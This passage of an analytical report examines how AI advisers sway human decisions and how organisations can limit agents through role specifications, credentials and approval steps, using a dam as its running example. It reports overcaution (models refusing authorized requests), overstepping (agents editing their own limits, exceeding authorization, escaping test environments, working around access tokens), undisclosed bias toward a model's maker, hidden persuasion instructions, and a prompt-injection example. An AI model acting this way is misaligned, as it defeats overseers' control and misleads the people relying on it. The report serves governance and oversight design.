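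Participants chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time, against the 50 percent expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The agent's separate preference about the final recommendation had a much weaker effect of 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory test, the four coin flips on the analysis correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that the agents influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier choices.

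Afterwards, participants remembered their choices well, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither research experience nor education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect.

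The 86 percent is not an error rate, because none of these choices was a mistake. Someone who has no strong view on how to weight farms may reasonably accept a good argument from a colleague, and participants had no farm of their own at stake. The researchers also registered their analysis plan slightly late, after the first 17 participants had begun, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out. Still, chance would very rarely produce a 72-point difference in a randomized trial of this size.

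The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55 percent of the analyses done without AI and 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes instead of 90. But only 11 people worked without AI, and 新智元 says they chose to, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

When analysts advise a river authority, the choices they make in their analysis matter more than their opinion of the final plan. The board normally sees a single estimate of flood damage, without the alternatives behind it. Even a careful, well-argued vote can therefore depend on an analyst's preference that nobody on the board knew about.

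Widespread use of one model would make this harder to notice. If 20 authorities each hired an independent analyst, and all the analysts used the same model, about 17 would choose the method it favoured, at the rate found in this study. A regulator might take their agreement as strong evidence that the method was right.

### Persuasion and dependence

An adviser with a harmful aim can exploit the same trust. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a PNAS experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. They gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas about money or emotions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each dilemma had four options, one designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, consulted an AI adviser and rated them again.

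A neutral adviser served as the control. A second had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same instruction plus a set of established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisers raised the odds that participants would prefer an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial dilemmas and 20 in the emotional ones. User satisfaction would have been a poor warning sign, since 87 and 79 percent of participants in the financial dilemmas called the misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 98 percent for the neutral one.

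People also have trouble identifying persuasion when the choice is real. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book that they would receive, and some talked to a model instructed to push sponsored titles. On average, 17.9 percent of the products that these participants identified as promoted were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The average fell to 9.5 percent when the model also concealed its intent.

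Asking people directly how much advice influenced them may detect its influence somewhat better than asking about trust. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalized advice changed people's behaviour without changing their ratings of the AI, but people whose advice was tailored to their context reported feeling more influenced by it.

Some users hand over decisions without any persuasion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed more than 1.5 million anonymized conversations with Claude. According to Tech Digest, about one in 1,300 showed signs of "reality distortion", in which the AI may have warped a user's beliefs. About one in 6,000 showed signs of "action distortion", in which users may have acted against their own values.

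The Decoder describes users who asked Claude "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and usually accepted the answer without objection. Claude wrote complete messages to romantic partners and relatives, and drew up career plans. Users gave up the decision voluntarily, and Claude went along with it. The researchers concluded that Claude was not pushing people in a particular direction.

These rates have no control group, so the transcripts don't show what people would have done without the AI, or whether a friend would have written much the same message. The rates also come from general use, so an employer can't use them to estimate how often its staff defer at work. They measure something much narrower than the trial's 86 percent, because they count only conversations with visible signs of harm. An analyst who quietly accepted the agent's view on how to weight farms would probably not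 be counted.

### Preferences that come with the product

A coin toss determined what the agent favoured in the trial, but in ordinary use this is largely up to the company that trained the model. Park calls the result "stacked delegation", in which the river authority delegates judgement to an AI after the vendor has already set limits on what it will recommend.

Park's behavioural feasible set describes those limits. An organisation asks a model the same neutrally worded question many times and records how often it recommends each option. These frequencies are its baseline, p₀. The feasible set contains every pattern of recommendations p that satisfies

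D_KL(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. κ is the largest distance the vendor's training allows. Better prompts can move the model within this limit, but they cannot raise it.

Suppose there are two options, and the model normally recommends one of them with probability p₀. To reverse the recommendation, users have to bring that probability below one half. This is possible only if κ is at least

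κ_rev = ½ ln(0.5 / p₀) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p₀))

This reversal threshold is about 0.51 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for a baseline of 0.90, 1.61 for 0.99, and 2.76 for 0.999. A model that recommends early release in 99 of 100 runs therefore needs about three times as much room to change its advice as one that recommends it in 90. An authority can calculate the threshold from the model's answers, but it cannot observe κ, so it can only apply pressure and see whether the recommendation changes.

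Park did this with 20 business dilemmas and 50 answers for each version. In one dilemma, tests at a food plant find contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the model has to recommend either continuing to monitor or halting production. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. The table covers only dilemmas where the model initially favoured the option in line with the vendor's values, such as halting production.

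| Model | Cases under pressure | Recommendations reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 30 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 57 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 1.7% |

The two Llama rows give the clearest evidence about training because they show the same model before and after it. Training also changed which of five groups Llama ranked as the top priority. Shareholders came first in 69 percent of answers before training and 28 percent afterwards, while customers rose from 8 to 42 percent.

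Some of this rigidity, which Park regards as a governance problem, may be good advice. A company's approaching bankruptcy does not make contaminated food safer, and many boards would want an adviser that said so. A fairer test of flexibility would add a fact that changes the right answer, such as the laboratory having mixed up its samples. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The differences between vendors are harder to dismiss. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation in seven of nine cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. Two authorities with the same papers and prompts might therefore get different advice because they had bought different products.

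A model's values can also bias its forecasts. When a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gives a lower probability if the company is Anthropic than if it is OpenAI. It usually does not disclose this influence. GPT models do not favour their own maker in this way. Either probability could look reasonable by itself, so the bias only shows when someone asks both versions of the question. A river authority could check for bias in the same way by asking for the chance that an embankment fails, once when the forecast will help the town and once when it will help the farmers.

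### When disagreeing is risky

An informed person may also follow advice because departing from it could hurt their career. In the 1997 model, better information gives the board more control, but if an employer punishes departures, even an employee who knows better follows the AI. With the earlier figures, the AI's recommendation would then prevail in 90 percent of cases instead of 72 percent, because the employee's own knowledge would no longer affect the outcome.

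The best-known dispute of this kind involves nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, the plaintiffs allege that the insurer relied on these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. They also allege that managers told employees to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

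The complaint says that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and calls this the software's error rate. Even if the figure is correct, it does not establish the error rate for all denials. The plaintiffs themselves estimate that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. The error rate among patients who did not appeal could be much lower.

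In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those about breach of contract and good faith to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The judge therefore did not rule on whether nH Predict had decided anyone's care, whether it was usually wrong, or whether UnitedHealth had punished employees for disagreeing.

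An employer can create the same pressure without threatening anyone. A busy clinician who can accept the predicted length of stay with one click, but must write two pages to extend it, will usually accept the prediction. Bader warns that oversight becomes "ceremonial" when managers must defend every departure from an algorithm, and recommends treating overrides as something to learn from. An employer could also require the same short explanation whether or not a clinician agrees with the software. That would remove the extra work of disagreeing, but it wouldn't protect clinicians from a manager who counts how often they disagree.

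### Presenting advice differently

Warnings are the easiest remedy, but they have a poor record. Requarth describes a 2026 experiment in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tries a more specific approach, an interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation. It would still have little to flag in an honest argument for one of two defensible options.

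Deciding before seeing the advice has better support. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, and the extra step did not make the task take longer. This was true whether the AI was right or wrong, so deciding first is useful only where the radiologists' own judgement adds something. Those who decided first were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

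The Anthropic trial suggests that forming an opinion early gives people limited protection against an agent's influence. According to 新智元, 60 percent of participants who had already taken a side switched when the agent argued for the other. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that disagreement from the agent made switching 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did. The researchers did not randomly choose who took a side first, so the participants who did may have been unusually confident or unusually willing to discuss their views.

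Recording early opinions also lets the authority measure how much the AI is deciding in practice. Each board member could write down a preferred plan before seeing the AI's ranking. After a year, the authority would know how often members had changed their minds, and how often they had moved to the AI's plan. If members switched often, the board could see which decisions the AI was settling and check whether the reasons for switching held up. Frequent switching would not prove that anything was wrong, since good advice ought to change minds.

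The theoretical case for rival advisers is strong. Park cites work by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole, who argue that advocates present evidence selectively but competition between them limits the damage because the losing side can appeal. The experimental support is more indirect. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that agents pulled people towards their position when the agents started out in agreement and remained consistent. Without that consistency, the people converged more readily among themselves. The agents took part in a group exchange as equals, so the result may not apply to a board with two formal advisers.

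IT之家 reports that the Anthropic researchers suggest a similar remedy, in which one agent presents the strongest case for each side or asks for the user's view first. They could test it by repeating their trial with two agents for each participant, one assigned to each option. If people still followed whichever agent spoke first, the second agent would have added work without returning the decision to them. The authority would also need advisers with different preferences, and two copies of one vendor's model may not differ enough.

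If the ranking is removed, one option still has to come first on the page. In the experiments with Jev, an added option that resembled an existing one had a larger effect when listed first than when listed last. The experiments tested a model, and people reading an unranked list might behave differently. An unranked list also leaves the earlier filtering in place. A board that sees five of 400 plans in random order still doesn't know what the other 395 contained, and reading all 400 would take far too long.

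The authority could give each board member the five plans in a different random order and add a sixth, drawn at random from those the AI rejected. If members tended to vote for whichever plan they saw first, the order would be affecting the result. If the sixth plan won more than occasionally, the AI would be discarding plans that the board wanted.

Another remedy is to show people the choices the AI has already made. For the farming cooperative, a display might list "output per hectare" next to the alternative, output per unit of cost. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026) describes two studies, one from the University of Washington and one from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, that showed people the decisions an agent had made without being asked to. Users deferred less and considered more alternatives, which had not happened when they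 only watched the agent. In interviews for the Google DeepMind study, 10 of 12 people said they watched agents to catch errors, but 11 of the 12 ended up doing other work.

Both studies also found that the displays took extra time or mental effort. Neither involved real stakes or compared the displays with an agent that asked questions before it started. If the benefit also occurs in real decisions, an authority could easily lose it by buying software that doesn't show these choices, because showing them would make board meetings longer.

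## Specifying the role and enforcing it with permissions

"The AI advises and the board decides" is too vague for an engineer to implement or an auditor to check. It leaves open whether the river authority's AI may call an engineer at three in the morning, order an extra snow survey or test a gate motor. A role specification states in writing what the system may see, propose, decide and do, and access controls can then block everything else.

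### Whether the job needs an agent

Arora and colleagues propose two documents. The first, the Agency Justification Record, sets out the team's case for using an agent. A job is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can fix the steps, or their order, in advance.
- Success depends on interpreting messy material, such as doctors' notes.
- The work involves reading or changing several separate systems.
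- People or software can check progress early enough to prevent harm.
- The team can limit the possible harm, for example with reversible actions or approval steps.
- The team has named a measurable advantage over the simpler program and a way to test for it.

A job is unsuitable for an agent if a fixed workflow already performs well enough, if nobody can verify the results, if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or if the design uses several agents only because it looks neat. Any one of these is enough, however many of the criteria for using an agent the job meets.

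One of their examples is a hospital system that prepares patients to go home. A coordinating agent directs three others: one for medication, one for insurance and appointments, and one for written instructions. The system meets all six criteria, and the team commits to cutting delays and medication errors by at least 20 percent over 90 patient stays. Setting the figure beforehand matters because a team can find some benefit in almost any finished system. An agent that reviews computer code fails four of the criteria because its steps are predictable, its material is structured, it only needs to read one code repository, and the expected gain is small. The team would use an ordinary language model with a prompt instead.

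The rule against high-stakes actions is harder to apply than it looks, because the result depends on which actions the team attributes to the agent. The hospital agent passes because a clinician has to sign the discharge, even though a mistake in a medication list can kill a patient.

The daily forecast at the dam would probably not justify an agent, because a fixed program can read gauges, forecast inflow, simulate releases and rank plans in the same order every time. Investigating faulty gauges and interpreting messages from landowners during a storm might justify one. Controlling the gates would not, because water released downstream cannot be recovered. An authority that completed this record honestly could decide to limit the system to advice on engineering grounds alone.

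### What the specification has to cover

If the record supports an agent, the second document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, sets the terms on which it works. It has six parts:

- Purpose gives the goal, the test of success and the conditions for stopping. The hospital agent stops if missing chart data stays unresolved for two hours. Without such a condition, an agent may simply keep trying.
- Authority sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose until a person approves, and those it may never take. The hospital agent may read charts and draft instructions, but it may never sign a discharge.
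- Information and memory names the trusted sources, which source wins a conflict and how long the agent keeps what it learns.
- Coordination says when the agent must ask a question, hand over the work or call a person. If the medication and insurance agents disagree, a clinician resolves it.
- Assurance lists the logs, monitors and attack tests that will show whether the limits hold. The team chooses them before launch.
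- Evolution says what the team must retest after a change to the model, tools or prompts, and how it can return to the earlier version.

The middle tier of authority, which Arora and colleagues call the advisory tier, is looser than a strict advisory limit because the agent may carry out an action as soon as a person approves it. This is level five on Sheridan's scale. To ensure that only people move the gates, the dam's policy would have to list "propose a gate movement" as something the AI may do alone and "move a gate" as something it may never do.

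Two senior practitioners advised on both documents, but nobody has yet tested the documents on a working system. Some parts are easy to translate into software, such as a list of permitted tools or a date for deleting data. Other parts are harder to translate. For example, no existing notation lets a computer check whether an agent is still pursuing the purpose the team wrote down.

### Delegation envelopes

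A list of permitted actions can fail because the same words describe different actions. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that "notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it or asking permission to send it. They propose a delegation envelope, which is the set of actions an institution has authorized in advance. An action is inside the envelope if it passes four tests:

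- semantic: it is what the person actually asked for
- evidentiary: it rests on sources that the rules accept and that are recent enough
- procedural: it follows the permitted method, including any required checks and a way to undo it
- institutional: whoever is acting has the authority to do it

The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must refer anything outside it to a person or do nothing. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may hold a domestic fare in the same cabin if the fare costs at most $200 more and the price is less than 15 minutes old. It asks about an increase close to the $200 cap. It may not buy the ticket or change an international trip without approval.

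Software often cannot be certain that an action passes, so the envelope can also use probabilities:

P(all four tests hold) ≥ α(R)

R is the severity of the action, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. If the dam's software has 98 percent confidence in each of the four tests, and the tests are independent, its confidence in all four is about 92 percent. That would be enough to call an engineer if a call required 90 percent, but not to order a survey flight if a flight required 99 percent. The flight would require about 99.75 percent confidence in each test.

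These percentages are useful only if they are accurate. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that current AI systems are equally fluent whether or not they have a good basis for what they say, and that the confidence they express has little connection to their reliability. The authority could check the percentages against past cases. Of 1,000 actions that the software rated 99 percent likely to be within the rules, reviewers should find that about 990 were. The authority would never collect enough cases of rare and severe actions to check them this way, so those actions belong outside the envelope, whatever confidence the software reports.

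The envelope also has to cover sequences of steps, because an institution may allow two steps separately but forbid them together. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a person who may draft payments and approve payments, but may not approve a payment they drafted. At the dam, a system might be allowed to correct faulty gauge readings and to propose releases. If it did both on the same night, it could alter the evidence for its own proposal.

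Armesto and Kolb present a framework without experiments, and both are executives at a company that builds related software. They acknowledge that an envelope shows only whether an action follows the institution's policy. If the policy is harmful, the envelope will authorize harmful actions.

### A specification for the dam

A short role specification for the river authority might read as follows.

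| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast inflow for ten days, simulate release plans and rank them for the board. Stop and ring the duty engineer if two gauges disagree by more than 20 centimetres for an hour. |
| May see | The authority's gauges, snow surveys, weather forecasts and gate positions. No personal details of residents. |
| May propose | Release plans, extra measurements and emergency board meetings. |
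| May decide | Which simulations to run, within a daily computing budget. |
| May do | Query approved sensors, save reports and ring the duty engineer. |
| May never do | Move a gate, send the operator a work order, issue warnings to the public or edit this specification. |
| Reserved for the board | Choosing a release plan, and setting how the ranking weighs crops against the town. |
| Reserved for the duty engineer | Changing an approved release by up to 5 percent. |
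| If the rule is unclear | Ask the chair of the board. If the chair does not answer within 20 minutes, the duty engineer decides. |
| After any update | Repeat the test on 200 past storms and every boundary case on file before using the new version. |

Suppose the board has ordered a release of 100 cubic metres per second, which the engineer may adjust by up to 5 percent. The AI recommends 104 to keep the reservoir below the level the board set. But the flow meter may be wrong by 3 percent, so the real release could be about 107, which would exceed the engineer's limit. Although the request is clear and the method is permitted, the doubt about the engineer's authority makes this a boundary case, so the AI has to ask the chair.

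The chair may be asleep when a request for approval arrives. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI in companies, would have the software cancel or hold an action if nobody answers. This is sensible for a bank transfer, but at a dam the reservoir keeps rising during the wait, so leaving the gate alone is also a decision with consequences. The board therefore has to choose the fallback in advance. In the specification above, the decision passes to another person instead of to the AI.

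### Which decisions to reserve

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* calls for human approval when an action is sensitive, irreversible or high-impact, such as permanently blocking a bank account, restarting a dangerous industrial process or releasing confidential information. Any one of these properties is enough, so the rule is cautious but very broad. Sending an email is irreversible, for example, so a person would have to approve every message. An authority could instead require approval for irreversible actions only when they might also cause serious harm.

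Severity has its own weakness because somebody has to estimate it. If the AI that drafts a release plan also rates how serious the plan is, an error in its model of the river could make a dangerous plan look routine. The authority can avoid this by classifying types of decision beforehand. For example, every release above a certain flow would go to the board, even when the AI expects no damage.

Neither criterion works well for small losses. Flooding one farmer's field for a week is minor for the valley and reversible by next season, but the farmer has a right to use her land. A criterion based on rights would reserve the decision for people because it takes something from a particular person, who may want to question whoever decided. It would also reserve many minor decisions, since almost every release affects somebody's land or water.

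The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, distinguishes questions of fact from questions of judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and patients should want the most accurate answer, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Questions of judgement depend on values, such as what immigration policy a country should have, or how to settle a conflict between one neighbour's right to play music and another's right to quiet. Schneier suggests that people could work out the rules and machines could apply them, sending hard cases back to people.

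Readers of the essay found problems with this line. One asked what should happen when somebody claims that a system is better than people at an ethical question, since people once thought of chess, too, as something only humans could do well. Another pointed out that a factual answer does not always settle a decision, since a society might reject self-driving cars even if they killed fewer people. A third doubted that human judgement deserves special status, because people's answers can depend on whether they have had lunch.

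Schneier's distinction between fact and judgement is more useful for dividing up a single decision than for sorting whole decisions into two groups. The chance that Plan B floods the town is a question of fact, but deciding whether to accept a 2 percent chance takes judgement. Even a cancer diagnosis involves both, because someone has to decide how likely cancer must be before a surgeon operates. The distinction identifies the part of a decision that needs a person, while severity and rights help to show when that part is important enough for a board's time.

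### Separate keys and delegation chains

Once the specification exists, the authority can enforce it through access rights. A credential is a digital key that a database or machine checks before it responds. The AI at the dam would have one credential for reading gauges and another for adding plans to the board's agenda. Only the operator's terminal would have the credential that the gate controller accepts. If the AI made a mistake or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a document, the controller would still reject its command.

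The AI also needs its own identity. If it logs in as the chief hydrologist, the records will attribute its actions to the hydrologist. A companion report on managing agents, included in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), recommends credentials that cover a defined task, expire and cannot pass from one agent to another. It also recommends that organisations decide what happens when an agent is still running after the person who authorised it has logged off. The organisation that uses the agent is responsible for much of this. The report cites Huawei Cloud's advice that users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, should not grant permissions with a single click just to save time.

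Agents often pass work to other agents, which makes authority harder to trace. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat each handover as a delegation that can carry several kinds of limit:

- scope, such as reading one folder
- condition, such as working only inside the office network
- time, such as one hour
- depth, the number of further handovers allowed
- group approval, such as consent from three of five named people

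An agent may then open a file only if it is in both of two groups:

permitted agents = agents working in the file's scope ∩ agents with a delegation from someone who may open the file

Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, every permission an agent holds traces back through an unbroken chain of delegation to a person who has that permission. The chain can pass through several agents. If the person loses access or the delegation expires, the agent loses access too, unless another valid chain supports the permission.

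In one example, a developer named Alice authorizes a planning agent for a limited time. The planner lets a second agent read design documents and a third agent change code. One document contains a hidden instruction to publish the company's code. The instruction may fool the reading agent, but that agent has no permission to publish anything. The planner would have to delegate that task to the coding agent, and the software would check that delegation separately.

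These checks are fast enough for ordinary use. In a simulated workplace with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long with the rules for agents as without them, because a small number were much slower. A separate trusted program has to confirm that three of the five people agreed before it records the delegation, because the core system does not count group approvals.

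Requiring several people to approve a decision protects against one member who is careless, bribed or easily persuaded. It protects much less if they all rely on the same AI summary, since they may miss the same mistake.

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, apply similar ideas to Brazil's armed forces. Their design gives an AI different permissions for four kinds of work. In administration, it may combine logistics and financial data fairly freely and write reports. In strategy, it may produce analyses and scenarios, while generals and the defence ministry decide. In operations, it may propose courses of action for the commander to approve. In tactical work, it may read live sensor data from a ship or aircraft, but only raise alerts and make suggestions. A human must approve any recommendation that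 would affect operational or weapon systems, and the design excludes autonomous use of force.

The tactical system shows why reading and acting need separate credentials. It can read some of the most sensitive data in the design but has very little freedom to act on it. If a single level of trust covered both, the armed forces would have to either withhold data the system needs to be useful or let it do too much. The design is still conceptual, and Braga and colleagues suggest testing a prototype in a simulated exercise and measuring how long approvals take and how often people override the AI.

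### Why a missing permission is stronger than an instruction

Telling a model what it may not do takes less work than building access controls, and models follow written rules much of the time. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own developers' published rules, using each developer's model as the judge. Anthropic's model complied in about 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent. These models are now old, and some of the failures came from poorly worded rules. For example, models lost marks for explaining how to perform CPR because a rule told them to give only generic advice in emergencies.

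Wording still matters with newer models. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) gave agents access to settings that included their own restrictions. Some requests named the protected settings, and others asked for a forbidden change without naming them. The table shows how many forbidden changes GPT-5.6 made.

| Safeguard | Indirect requests | Direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
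| Instruction naming the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Instruction naming the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Software check on every change | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each instruction stopped only the requests that matched its wording. With both instructions, 4 of 36 forbidden changes still went through. Under the software check, the agent still attempted 26 forbidden changes in 72 requests, but none succeeded. Legitimate changes went through about as often as with no safeguard.

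An agent may also lack the facts it needs to follow its rules. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95 to 41 percent, but the agents did not receive the details needed to apply those rules. An agent cannot follow a ban on sending files to outsiders if it does not know who is an outsider. Software that can look up the recipient can check this.

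Removing a tool prevents its use more reliably than forbidding it in a prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compared the two methods on 200 tasks. When a prompt listed the permitted tools and banned the rest, compliance varied widely between models, and a model's general ability did not predict it. When software removed the banned tools from the list before the model saw it, no model used them, since a model cannot choose a tool it does not have.

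Relying on the model's judgement can also block legitimate work. *SudoBench* (2026) gave models information about who had authorized what. They refused about 91 percent of unauthorized requests, but carried out only 54 to 58 percent of authorized ones. Some refused simply because the data seemed sensitive. At the dam, an AI could refuse an authorized request to read a gauge during a storm.

Instructions are still worth having. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a report finding that the instructions and surrounding software in a released product could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But these measures don't rule it out. The paper argues that a limit can be enforced only at the point where a model's choice becomes an action.

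In several incidents in 2026, agents went beyond their restrictions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases with minimal impact. For instance, Claude worked around a fee or access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

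These incidents support using access controls, but they also show how those controls fail. If somebody forgets to switch on a network restriction, the AI is restrained only by its instructions. The software that enforces a restriction can also have flaws. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. An authority therefore needs to test its restrictions by trying to break them. The safest arrangement for the dam would have no network connection between the AI and the gate controller.

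### What permissions cannot stop

Suppose the AI at the dam has no credential for the gates. It ranks Plan B first because it relies on an outdated riverbed survey, the board approves the plan, and the operator carries it out. The river then floods the town. Every access check worked and every log shows a valid authorization, because access rights control who performs an action, and the right people performed this one.

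The same is true of Brazil's proposed system. It may help prioritize targets using criteria set by commanders, but it has no permission to fire. A commander with two minutes to decide may never look beyond the target at the top of the list. The approval step would then leave the commander with formal authority but little real authority.

Workplace habits can turn a system's advice into decisions without any technical change. In the interviews for *From Tool to Agent*, some systems in the "manager" role only made recommendations, but everyone came to expect workers to follow them. *From Tool to Agent* calls this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because workers still answer for outcomes they no longer really decide. An employer cannot fix this by removing the software's permissions, because the software can already only make recommendations.

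Agents can also misuse access they legitimately hold. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents did more than the user had authorized in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help. A user who asks an agent to tidy an inbox has to let it delete messages, and the access system cannot single out the messages the user would have kept.

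Read access can also leak information. An agent fetches a web page by sending an address to an outside computer, and the agent can put confidential data in that address. A "read-only" AI at the dam should therefore be able to query only a fixed list of sensors and forecasts.

### Approving rules instead of acts

An agent that takes 2,000 steps a day would need more than 33 hours of human attention if each approval took one minute. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus accepts that approving every action will become impossible, and recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Armesto and Kolb similarly argue that institutions already delegate by approving rules. For example, a company does not ask its directors to sign every travel booking.

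Goujon (2026), an executive at IBM France, takes this view further in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, arguing that large computer systems have become too complex for people to steer component by component, so people should set the rules instead. AI could then repair faults in under a minute, provided that every autonomous act is explicitly authorized, continuously audited and reversible. The one-minute figure is a design target, and the book reports no measurements. Nobody can reverse a release of water, so people would keep control of the dam's gates even under this proposal.

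Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared setting rules in advance with deciding on individual actions. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those that an AI reviewer had flagged. A third wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

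| | Approve every action | AI reviewer flags actions | Rules set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed the decision. When asked, they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw. That approval rate may be high partly because people who had chosen "never" did not see the request. But the 39.6 percent includes everything the "never" rules blocked, so this cannot explain the whole difference.

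The experiment is a warning about how people write rules, but it does not show that firm rules fail, since the 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. The stakes were imaginary, and Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. A river authority with lawyers and engineers would probably write more decisive rules than someone spending 11 minutes on an online study.

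Enforcing firm rules still requires software that correctly identifies the actions they cover. Yan also built a program that used a language model to sort tools into categories such as spending or deleting. With a "never" rule in place, the program let through 14 percent of the tools the rule should have stopped and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

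The more a rule leaves open, the less people decide by approving it. The standing order that shuts a gate when a turbine fails specifies the action completely, so the board has made the decision and the software only has to detect the failure. An order to "keep the river below three metres at the lowest cost" leaves the AI to choose whose land floods, and the board may not learn of that choice until afterwards. The authority could use rules like the turbine order for emergencies and small adjustments, and reserve any choice between the town and the farms for the board.

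*Subjects, Not Authors* raises the possibility that agents will help write the limits that bind them. An authority short of staff might well ask its AI to draft the next role specification, and a board that approves a 60-page draft could miss a clause that widens the AI's access. Software that doesn't rely on the AI can list every permission the new version adds. The board could then vote on each added permission separately, which would take far less time than approving each of the AI's actions.

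## Testing whether human approval is real

A board can approve every permission in a new role specification without reading any of them, and the minutes would still record valid approvals. An approval step requires a person to say yes before a proposed action goes ahead. To find out whether that step has any effect, an authority has to check what its reviewers are given to work with, and then test which problems they catch.

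### What a reviewer needs

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), oversight works only if the person can change the outcome, understands the situation adequately, has self-control and intends to do the job properly. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives similar conditions for people who review AI work in software security, and a way to measure each. The table adapts five of them to the river authority.

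| Reviewers need | How the authority can check |
|---|---|
| Information | Look through past decisions for missing evidence, sources or margins of error |
| Time | Compare the usual review time with the time available, and count the proposals waiting |
| Competence | Count the planted errors that reviewers find without help from the AI |
| Independence | Check whom they report to, and how often they recorded a view before seeing the AI's |
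| Power to refuse | Hold a drill and time how long it takes them to stop the system |

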